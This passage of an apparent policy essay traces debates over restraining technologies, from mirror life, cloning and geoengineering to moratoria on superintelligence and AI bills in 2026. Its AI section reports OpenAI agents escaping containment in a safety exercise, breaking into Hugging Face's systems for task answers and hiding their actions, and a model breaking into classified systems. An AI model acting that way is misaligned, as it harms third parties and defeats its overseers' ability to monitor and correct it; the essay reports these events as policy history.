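Others soon made similar calls. Participants at a 2025 conference at Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with voluntary commitments and an international code of conduct. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that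 he was disappointed there had been no immediate moratorium.

The first significant restriction came in July 2026, about nineteen months after the warning in *Science*. A footnote in that month's U.S. Government policy on high-risk research lists the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes for which the policy bars federal funding. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern. In September, Huxiu reported that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

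Mirror organisms are still hypothetical, as *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) noted in November. By most expectations they are at least a decade away, according to *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. The scientists behind the 2024 warning spoke of 10 to 30 years, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*. Researchers have made enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, but not a working mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that a mirror cell would need to build its proteins.

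Mirror life is the clearest case of people debating whether a technology is desirable before anyone had restricted or demonstrated it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, find this order reassuring, because the argument over bird flu began only after an experiment was finished. The two microbiologists had defended gain-of-function research in 2014, so they do not habitually support restriction. They ask whether an experiment addresses a problem that needs solving, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks, and whether anyone can reduce those risks. They think most mirror molecules largely pass this test and that mirror organisms fail it.

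Restraint has been easy so far because hardly anyone wants the organism itself. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, but Sebastian Oehm, co-founder of a company working on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that "mirror bacteria are not very useful, but very dangerous". The dispute is over intermediate steps such as building a mirror ribosome, which could make useful proteins cheaply but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Fady would rather nobody built the ribosome, though he could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell.

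Some scientists doubt the danger. The biochemist David Perrin says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. It is also unclear how much the 2024 warning achieved on its own. The funding ban was part of a policy on gain-of-function research, which the White House was already writing because of years of anger over COVID-19. The warning probably led the White House to add mirror organisms to the policy's list.

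### The controversies that people forget

All these examples come from controversies that people remember. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it has been, because new weapons and failed treaties get more attention than machines that nobody built. His examples include Edward Teller's plans for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Later observers often assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even when people gave it up because of risk, treaty commitments or infighting.

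Forgotten cases could also make the shift look like a better predictor than it is. If specialists argued over a technology and then quietly dropped it, the shift would have led to no rule, but few historians would study the case. Other technologies may have acquired rules with hardly any moral debate, and those are also unlikely to appear in a list of famous controversies. Sometimes people held back without a rule or a moral debate. Verfassungsblog gives the example of mechanised sawmills, which English investors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

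Hindsight also affects which examples people choose. People looking for precedents for restraint often cite human cloning because there are no known cloned children. In 1975 they might have cited IVF too. People stopped citing IVF as it became ordinary, so restraint looks more successful than it was.

Four cases are still enough to disprove the claim that the shift always comes before rules or always leads to them. Governments passed germline laws before the shift, and geoengineering specialists argued mainly about desirability for well over a decade without a binding national or international rule. Showing that the shift makes a rule more likely would take many more cases, including technologies that never went through a shift.

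Even if a rule had followed the shift in all four cases, that would have proved little. If rules followed only 47% of such shifts, four out of four would still happen about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). That calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which they are not. Germany dealt with cloning and germline editing in a single statute, and Paul Berg, who led the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, helped to organise the 2015 gene-editing summit.

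## Why did some restraints last and others fail?

In 1974 biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments, then resumed most of the work within a year. The same year, Congress suspended US funding for research on living fetuses for four months, and that suspension grew into decades of limits on embryo research. People called both pauses moratoria, but they had little else in common. Herzog and Parson think a lot depends on why people wanted a pause, so they sorted twelve historical cases into three types by motive. Seven cases come from diplomacy, including whaling, nuclear testing and mining in Antarctica, and five come from biology. Only a slim majority fit one type cleanly.

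### Three reasons to pause

People adopt a risk-management moratorium to gain time to study a poorly understood danger and learn to control it. The moratorium has to stop the dangerous activity but allow research into the danger. It should end only when outsiders, as well as the researchers, have good reason to trust the new controls. Researchers often support such a pause themselves, out of caution or because they expect stricter rules if they don't. These pauses usually fail because researchers run them for their own convenience. The 1974 pause worked because laboratories could develop containment without doing the feared experiments, and because the rules that followed were stricter than proved necessary. In the 2012 bird flu pause, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complained that many of his colleagues had engaged in "an academic exercise of self-justification" instead of listening.

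A principled-conflict moratorium comes about when opponents think an activity is wrong in itself but can't get it banned outright. To win a pause, they usually need allies who worry about risks, so the pause often comes with a scientific assessment that cannot settle whether the activity is wrong. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986, and planned to reconsider after a scientific report in 1990. The scientists concluded that some stocks could withstand limited hunting. The majority kept the moratorium anyway, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Norway resumed whaling in 1993, while Japan went on killing whales under an exception for research. In such conflicts, opponents of the activity prefer a broad pause that is hard to end, and supporters prefer the opposite. Delay can still help if something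 makes the dispute less important, as stem cells made without embryos did for embryo research.

Governments use a bargaining moratorium to stop one another from taking tempting actions that would wreck a negotiation. It has to be fair enough that everyone complies, and it should last until they reach agreement. But with a moratorium in place, they may stop negotiating. In 1994 members of the new World Trade Organization suspended one type of complaint about intellectual property for five years, then kept extending the suspension without discussing the substance. Even an unfinished bargain can be useful, though. The countries that claim parts of Antarctica set their claims aside indefinitely, and in 2016 every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was observing a moratorium on tests, although the treaty banning them had not come into force.

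### Which type were the four cases?

Herzog and Parson describe the cloning moratoria as a mix of risk management and principled conflict. In 2016 they suspected that basing a largely moral objection on safety was unstable. Little has tested that arrangement in the ten years since, because nobody has made human cloning safe.

They class the flu researchers' 2012 pause and the 2014 funding pause as risk management. The label fits the 2014 pause better, because the 2012 pause was meant more to reassure people than to find out whether they were right to worry. The American suspension of 2025 is even harder to classify, because its stated purpose was safety but much of its political support came from anger about COVID-19.

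Germline editing was not among the twelve cases. The conditions that the 2015 summit set were partly risk management, because researchers can work on safety, but they also required broad social consensus, which no experiment could produce. The moratorium that Berg, Lander and others proposed in 2019 also had an element of bargaining, because its notice period would have kept countries from going ahead unannounced.

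Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on geoengineering, most of which did not say what benefit it would bring or how. They thought a moratorium to manage risk fitted best, followed later by one for bargaining among the dozen or so powers able to act alone. They expected principled opposition to fade as the climate got worse, but the non-use campaign and the American state bans suggest that it has not so far. The campaigners might reject the label "principled", since they argue from regional risks and the lack of fair institutions. In practice the label may not matter much. Herzog and Parson point out that people who demand near-certainty about safety behave like people who object on principle, because no assessment can remove every doubt.

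### The dilemma of scope

Herzog and Parson drew on the cloning bills to describe a general dilemma in deciding what a restriction should cover. A broad restriction stops valuable work that nobody meant to prevent, while a narrow one soon misses new techniques and is reduced to a symbolic commitment and some paperwork. The gain-of-function pause of 2014 was too broad when it stopped work on animals for testing MERS treatments, and Britain's embryo law of 1990 was too narrow to cover the method used to clone Dolly the sheep.

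Legislators can try to avoid this dilemma by banning a result instead of a method, as Canada did with cloning. That works when the result is easy to recognise, like a cloned child. It works less well for virus experiments with unpredictable results, where the American policy of 2026 just leaves the dilemma to reviewers. People also dispute the definitions. The New Atlantis' *The Case Against Cloning-for-Biomedical-Research* criticises some bills for defining "cloning" as placing a cloned embryo in a uterus, so that making the embryo did not count.

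Geoengineering has no natural boundary, since a small test differs from a planetary intervention only in degree. Regulators would have to choose what to measure (the area, the duration, the mass of particles or the sunlight reflected) and then where to draw the line. Parson and the physicist David Keith earlier proposed drawing two lines. Governments would suspend everything above a high threshold, allow research below a much lower one, and postpone decisions about anything in between until they knew more. This seems sensible for people who worry about physical harm, but it doesn't address objections to the purpose of the research.

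### Conditions that make restraint easier

Even a well-designed pause will fail if many people badly want the activity and can do it in secret. The table compares the four cases on six conditions that plausibly affect whether a restraint lasts.

| | Reproductive cloning | Germline editing | Gain-of-function research | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A few people who want a copy | Few couples with a medical need; perhaps many who want enhancement | Some virologists and health agencies | Possibly whole countries, as warming worsens |
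| Substitutes | IVF, donated eggs and sperm | Embryo testing, for nearly all couples | Safer flu and vaccine research, though scientists dispute its value | Emission cuts, at much greater cost |
| Cost and visibility | Costly in eggs and surrogates; a clinic could hide it for a while | Cheap tools; one team hid it until after a birth | Needs a secure laboratory; outsiders may learn of it only on publication | Cheap for a state; hard to hide at a useful scale |
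| Capable actors | Nobody yet, safely | Many laboratories, though not safely | Specialised laboratories | About a dozen states |
| Existing regulator | The FDA and fertility authorities | The FDA and fertility authorities | Research funders, with little power over private work | None for the world as a whole |
| Profit before the contested step | Cloned livestock and pets | IVF, embryo testing and gene therapy for patients | Grants and publications | Almost none |

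Visibility matters because people can sign an agreement and ignore it. A nuclear power station is impossible to hide, but AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* acknowledges that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against them.

There may be fewer capable actors than it seems. In the same essay, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that a few places do most of the inventing in any industry, and that when regulation crushes the industry in one of them, the work seldom moves abroad. Copying is much easier than inventing, so if Heninger is right, a restraint has a better chance before a technology has been shown to work than afterward. This may help explain why rules on mirror life look promising while those on bird flu experiments came late.

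An existing regulator helps a restraint last, partly because people blame officials for approving something harmful but rarely for turning down something good. This makes officials more cautious, but not necessarily better at judging technologies. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thinks this asymmetry in blame lets regulators hold back technologies worth many billions of dollars.

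Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, found that states more readily abandoned technologies that needed long development, had an uncertain payoff and offered no profitable uses along the way. By this standard, the restraint on germline editing is the most likely of the four to fail. Companies and hospitals will keep improving gene editors for patients whether or not embryo editing is allowed, so embryo editing will get easier even if nobody funds it directly. The commercial cloning of horses has done much less to make human cloning safe.

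### Three technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which someone gave up large benefits. Its series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (Heninger, 2023) begins with geoengineering. It puts the direct cost of cooling the planet at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the global benefit at roughly a thousand times as much by mid-century.

Any single actor has a much weaker incentive. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year, a coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company would barely break even and might face a boycott. The global figure therefore makes restraint look harder than it has been. Heninger shows how restraint can sustain itself. Before 2006, scientists published one or two papers a year on the subject. Governments will not use a method that nobody has tested outdoors, and opponents resist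 outdoor tests partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe.

Nuclear power is a better test because countries with similar technology made different choices. France built reactors quickly after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate, and they came to supply 70% of its electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them led each year to $1.6 billion in extra operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion.

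The United States never banned nuclear power nationally. Instead its regulator kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. For 35 years after 1978, nobody there started a reactor that was later finished. Heninger estimates what Americans gave up by supposing that, under better rules, nuclear power would have cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal and replaced it for a fifth of the country's electricity:

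4 billion MWh × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year

That excludes the deaths and emissions from burning coal. But nuclear power would have saved almost no money compared with natural gas, which was already displacing coal, so by the 2010s much of the financial incentive for nuclear power had gone.

The third study concerns human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Korzekwa writes that such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one on a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route. Medical ethics and review boards were obstacles, but so were weak incentives, because it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling two months earlier.

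The restraint on human challenge trials has also loosened. According to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*, these trials were indispensable in developing the R21 malaria vaccine, and a 2025 *New Scientist* editorial was titled *Human challenge trials have never been more popular*. The older norm seems to have been against trials that looked reckless, and it weakened as researchers learned to run them safely.

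Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason to doubt all three studies is uncertainty about who would have received the gains. That seems right, though it casts the least doubt on the German case, where the government chose to bear a cost that people could estimate.

### How technologies become entrenched

Entrenchment works through several mechanisms, and a technology can have one without the others.

Sunk investment makes a technology more expensive to abandon, because most of the money has been spent before the argument starts. AI Impacts cites an estimate that electricity from a new American nuclear plant costs $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour, while keeping an existing plant running costs only $29. That helps explain why the United States stopped building reactors but still got about a fifth of its electricity from old ones. Sunk investment doesn't make stopping impossible, however, since Germany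 closed working plants.

Once people depend on a technology, banning it disrupts the lives of users who had no part in the original decision. Italy had four nuclear plants to close. If French voters had made the same choice after France's reactors were running, the country would have had to replace most of its electricity supply.

The experts who know a subject best also have the most to lose from restraint, because their careers depend on the work. The flu researchers who ran the 2012 pause had built their laboratories around the research they were pausing. They may have been sincere, but a pause run by outsiders would have been easier to trust.

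Legal precedent can protect an activity even while the law against it stands. US officials read the annual ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos as permitting work on stem cells that others had already taken from embryos. George W. Bush funded work on existing cells under that reading, and Barack Obama extended the funding to new ones in 2009. Opponents sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2012. To stop this funding by law, they would now have to get Congress to change the ban's wording.

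Herzog and Parson doubt that small geoengineering experiments would start such a process, because states will make the main decisions and there will probably never be a private market in global cooling. They see the closest parallel in military contracting, where suppliers gain influence over the agencies that buy from them. That parallel has looked stronger since Stardust began seeking government contracts. As a safeguard, they suggest building breakpoints into research programmes, so that work stops at set stages unless someone openly decides to continue.

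### Was it restraint, or did nobody want it enough?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that societies give up only what they can easily do without. Countries could reject nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but several built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. Human cloning has been easy to give up because it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. The authors think controls fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and they cite Britain's failed nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery. Their argument deserves an answer, even though they run a company that aims to automate all work and their essay ends with a job advertisement.

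Its weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome, because the advantage can be called overwhelming if a technology spreads and too small or too slow if it doesn't. Even their best example, nuclear weapons, is mixed, since only about ten countries have them, far fewer than could build them. Heninger's list of restraints has weak entries too. It includes not cloning the most effective soldiers, but this would be impractical anyway because each clone would take about eighteen years to reach fighting age.

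The two explanations also overlap, because moral disapproval works largely by changing incentives. A scientist who expects to be shunned for cloning a child, for example, has less reason to try. So it is more useful to ask whether people would have gone ahead if nobody had disapproved and there had been no rules against it.

Italy and France had similar incentives to build nuclear reactors, since both had little oil, but their politics differed. Incentives alone can't easily explain why Italy rejected reactors while France built dozens.

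Behaviour can also change while the law stays the same. In *Human reproductive cloning*, Greely (2020) found it surprising that nobody had announced a plan to clone a baby in the nearly seven years since researchers first cloned human embryos. Would-be cloners had announced such plans around 2000, when the science was far worse. The laws had hardly changed since then, and many countries had never banned reproductive cloning, according to Genetic Literacy Project's extract from the same article. New laws therefore can't explain why the announcements stopped. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge offers a simpler explanation: "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*).

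Writing from the time can correct hindsight, however. In 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones "just another form of racism" in *WIRED*, according to Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability*. At least some influential people did not yet see cloning as something nobody wanted.

The reasons for a restraint also become clearer when the reward for breaking it rises. A few years ago, American utilities were closing nuclear plants because gas was cheap. Demand for electricity is now growing, partly because of data centres, and *Big Tech's AI boom is reviving America's nuclear power debate*, by Jacobs, describes companies and officials considering whether to reopen old reactors and build new ones. In May 2025 the president ordered the regulator to limit design changes during construction, though Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear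 Again?* that Congress has not made those limits law. The America First Policy Institute, which wants state bans lifted, reports in *Nuclear Moratoria* (2025) that many states still ban or restrict new plants. The American restraint therefore seems to have rested partly on cheap gas and partly on political decisions that have outlasted it.

Germline editing may soon provide a similar test, because investors are now backing companies that hope to edit embryos. If legislators keep the bans once a clinic can offer paying customers a reliable procedure, lack of demand will no longer explain why the bans have lasted.

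## Has the argument about advanced AI made the shift?

Early critics of artificial intelligence (AI) questioned both its feasibility and its desirability. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligent behaviour depends on having a body, practical skills and a feel for the situation, and that programmers could not write all this down as rules. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that was the wrong thing to argue about. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that the limits on using computers were "statable only in terms of oughts".

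Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and was disturbed when people confided in it. He thought computers should not replace therapists or judges, whether or not they could do the work. In the book, he recalls that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and answered "nothing". That answer addresses whether a computer could judge, but not whether it should. McCarthy attacked the book in a review called "An Unreasonable Book", so by 1976 specialists were disagreeing publicly about desirability. However, they were disagreeing about particular uses of computers, not about machines more intelligent than people.

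The debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, is better dated to 2000 than to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good made a lone prediction of such machines. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that people should give up developing the most dangerous kinds of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and other technologists published replies.

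### Doubt as a reply to concern

Interest grew after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Many AI researchers responded that superintelligence was too remote to worry about, much as Abelson had said of genetic engineering in 1971. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

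In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked 80 leading researchers when superintelligence would arrive. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Three-quarters therefore expected it eventually. Etzioni asked only about timing, so a researcher who expected superintelligence in 30 years could have been very worried and still counted towards his headline. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected to this in a reply that November.

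Press coverage in those years was mostly favourable. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) covers thirty years of *New York Times* articles up to 2016. The articles were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI had grown in the later years. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that five newspapers wrote about AI's benefits more often than its risks. Both studies end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't date any later shift.

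### From a pause to a prohibition

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 people soon signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

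The letter's main argument was a series of questions beginning "Should we", including whether to "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The letter raised the question of desirability while the word "might" left feasibility open. No leading laboratory paused its work after the letter appeared.

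In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who wanted to build superintelligence carefully and people who wanted nobody to build it could both sign, so the statement is better evidence that the signatories took the risk seriously than that they agreed on what to do.

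The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 was more definite, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The signatories held widely different political views. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) names among them Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

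The 2023 letter would have paused work on the next generation of ordinary models for a fixed time. The 2025 statement would let that work continue but forbid a technology that did not yet exist, with no end date. Its conditions closely resemble those the gene-editing summit set in 2015 and, like them, do not specify who would decide that scientists agree or that the public accepts the technology.

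### A bill to ban superintelligence

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The draft text (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. Opponents could oppose the bill without denying that superintelligence was coming. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* set aside Sanders's claim that AI would soon be smarter than people with the words "Whether or not that is true", and argued from economic growth and competition with China.

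The heads of the laboratories were also arguing more about rivals than about feasibility. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms.

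An accident then gave the campaign a triggering event. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find answers to their assigned task, and tried to hide their actions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* points out.

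That announcement, on 3 September, was for a bill Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Unlike the 2025 statement, the bill sets no conditions for lifting the ban, so doing that would take another act of Congress.

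The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matched people at a broad range of tasks would therefore be illegal, although most people would call that human-level AI.

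Del Schlangen, writing for Reason in November, found that the bill's full text also outlaws systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The bill's sponsors had said while promoting it that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, the bill would criminalise systems that companies already use. It would cover people who broke the law recklessly as well as those who did so on purpose.

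Schlangen opposes the bill, but the criticism follows from its wording. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then repeats the process. But Schlangen notes that the original bill uses the term once and never defines it. The drafters face the same dilemma of scope that Herzog and Parson found in the cloning bills.

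The psychologist Gary Marcus opposed the bill for different reasons. A leading sceptic about feasibility, he had long argued that the methods behind today's chatbots would not lead to human-level AI. Fortune's *Gary Marcus*, a list of his columns, includes one from February 2025 with a title stating that pure scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power, "has failed to produce AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people). Yet in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) argued mainly about the terms on which development should proceed, and did not claim that the bill would ban something impossible. He objected that a permanent ban by one country was too broad, would leave the United States behind and paid too little attention to present harms. He was open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and preferred a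 rule that would let developers build more powerful systems once they had convinced an independent authority that they could control them.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including an OpenAI safety researcher who said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

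### Britain and China

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill in the British Parliament in September. Such bills rarely become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that this one targets AI that could seriously damage national security because it can circumvent or subvert human authorities. This defines superintelligence by what it could do to a government rather than by comparison with human intelligence. Courts would have to judge in advance what a system could do, but not how intelligent it is. The bill would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The campaign group ControlAI, which Miotti runs, drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

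Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked for control of advanced AI rather than a ban. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always remain in control, and proposed that the G20 group of large economies agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

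Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the prime minister reading from it. The institute wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. It also believed, again with great uncertainty, that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The institute kept the "if" that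 Nordmann accused others of dropping. Burnham was less careful, saying in a statement that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay stating that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The essay gives this risk one sentence, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It calls for faster and better coordinated international governance.

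jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports the view of the China specialist Matt Sheehan that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk, but notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Chinese companies, in this account, have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Trump said on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but neither government has explained what these are.

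### Licensing without a licensing law

The firmest American restriction so far came from the executive branch and concerned existing models. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at breaking into computers. Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that within hours it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". In June, Trump issued an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to let the government examine their leading models before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, called the order scaffolding for a workable system of regulation that Trump had failed to make mandatory.

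A week later the government went further. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Mythos and a scaled-back version, Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both until 1 July. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) took the episode as further evidence that everyone involved needed a more stable system. OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

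In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal outlet Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. These measures control who may use a model and when a company may release it, but they do not limit how capable a model a company may develop. Trump told the UN in September that AI would be renamed "super intelligence", which does not suggest that he wants to forbid it.

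### What the public thinks

For several years, polls have found more Americans concerned than excited about AI. The people who are concerned probably don't object mainly because they think AI won't work. But the polls don't show that they want a ban, or that they expect superintelligence, since people can worry about something they think unlikely.

Some concern about AI is unrelated to how capable it may become. Cappelletti cites a 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

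### Those who still doubt it

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most thorough recent case against expecting superintelligence. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and the even slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Because safety rules and habits limit the later stages, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea, because they think what matters is how much power a system has, which people can limit with audits, monitoring and restricted access. They predict, for example, that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. They favour preparing society to withstand accidents and misuse, and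 they oppose restricting who may develop AI, partly because that would concentrate power.

Progress since then has weakened part of this case. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that rapid progress on well-specified tasks in a laboratory is compatible with slow adoption outside it. But slow adoption offers little protection if the danger starts in the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal exercise, not serving customers. Narayanan and Kapoor might call that an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, and they could be right, but OpenAI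 took two weeks to notice, which is a reason not to rely on monitoring.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks restrictions are premature. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Financial Times* that debate about existential risk could wait until somebody had a design for a system that learned as well as a cat. He has compared regulating superhuman AI to regulating transatlantic jet flights in 1925. He may still be right that language models lack an animal's understanding of the physical world, but this no longer shows that restrictions are premature, because models can already break into secure systems and speed up AI research without learning the way a cat does.

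Other critics regard talk of superintelligence as marketing. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that claims about all-powerful machines, including frightening ones, make the companies' products sound more impressive and distract from harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. The companies do have an incentive to make such claims, and Miotti notes that Sam Altman describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company". But that incentive doesn't make the claims false, and it can't easily explain why employees would endorse a bill that could close their employers, or why the AI Security Institute and a Chinese party journal, which have no models to sell, have raised concerns too.

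### Two different answers

AI already in use and superintelligence are at different stages, so they need separate dates.

| | AI already in use | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| First serious desirability debate | 1976 | 2000 |
| Demonstration | 2022–23, for general-purpose chatbots | None |
| Desirability dominates | From about 2023 | Among campaigners, from 2023; among legislators working on it, during 2026; among specialists, not clearly |

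The dates for AI already in use are approximate because the term covers many technologies. People still dispute whether a chatbot can do a particular job reliably, but those arguing about data centres, deepfakes and the release of models that can hack mostly assume that the technology works.

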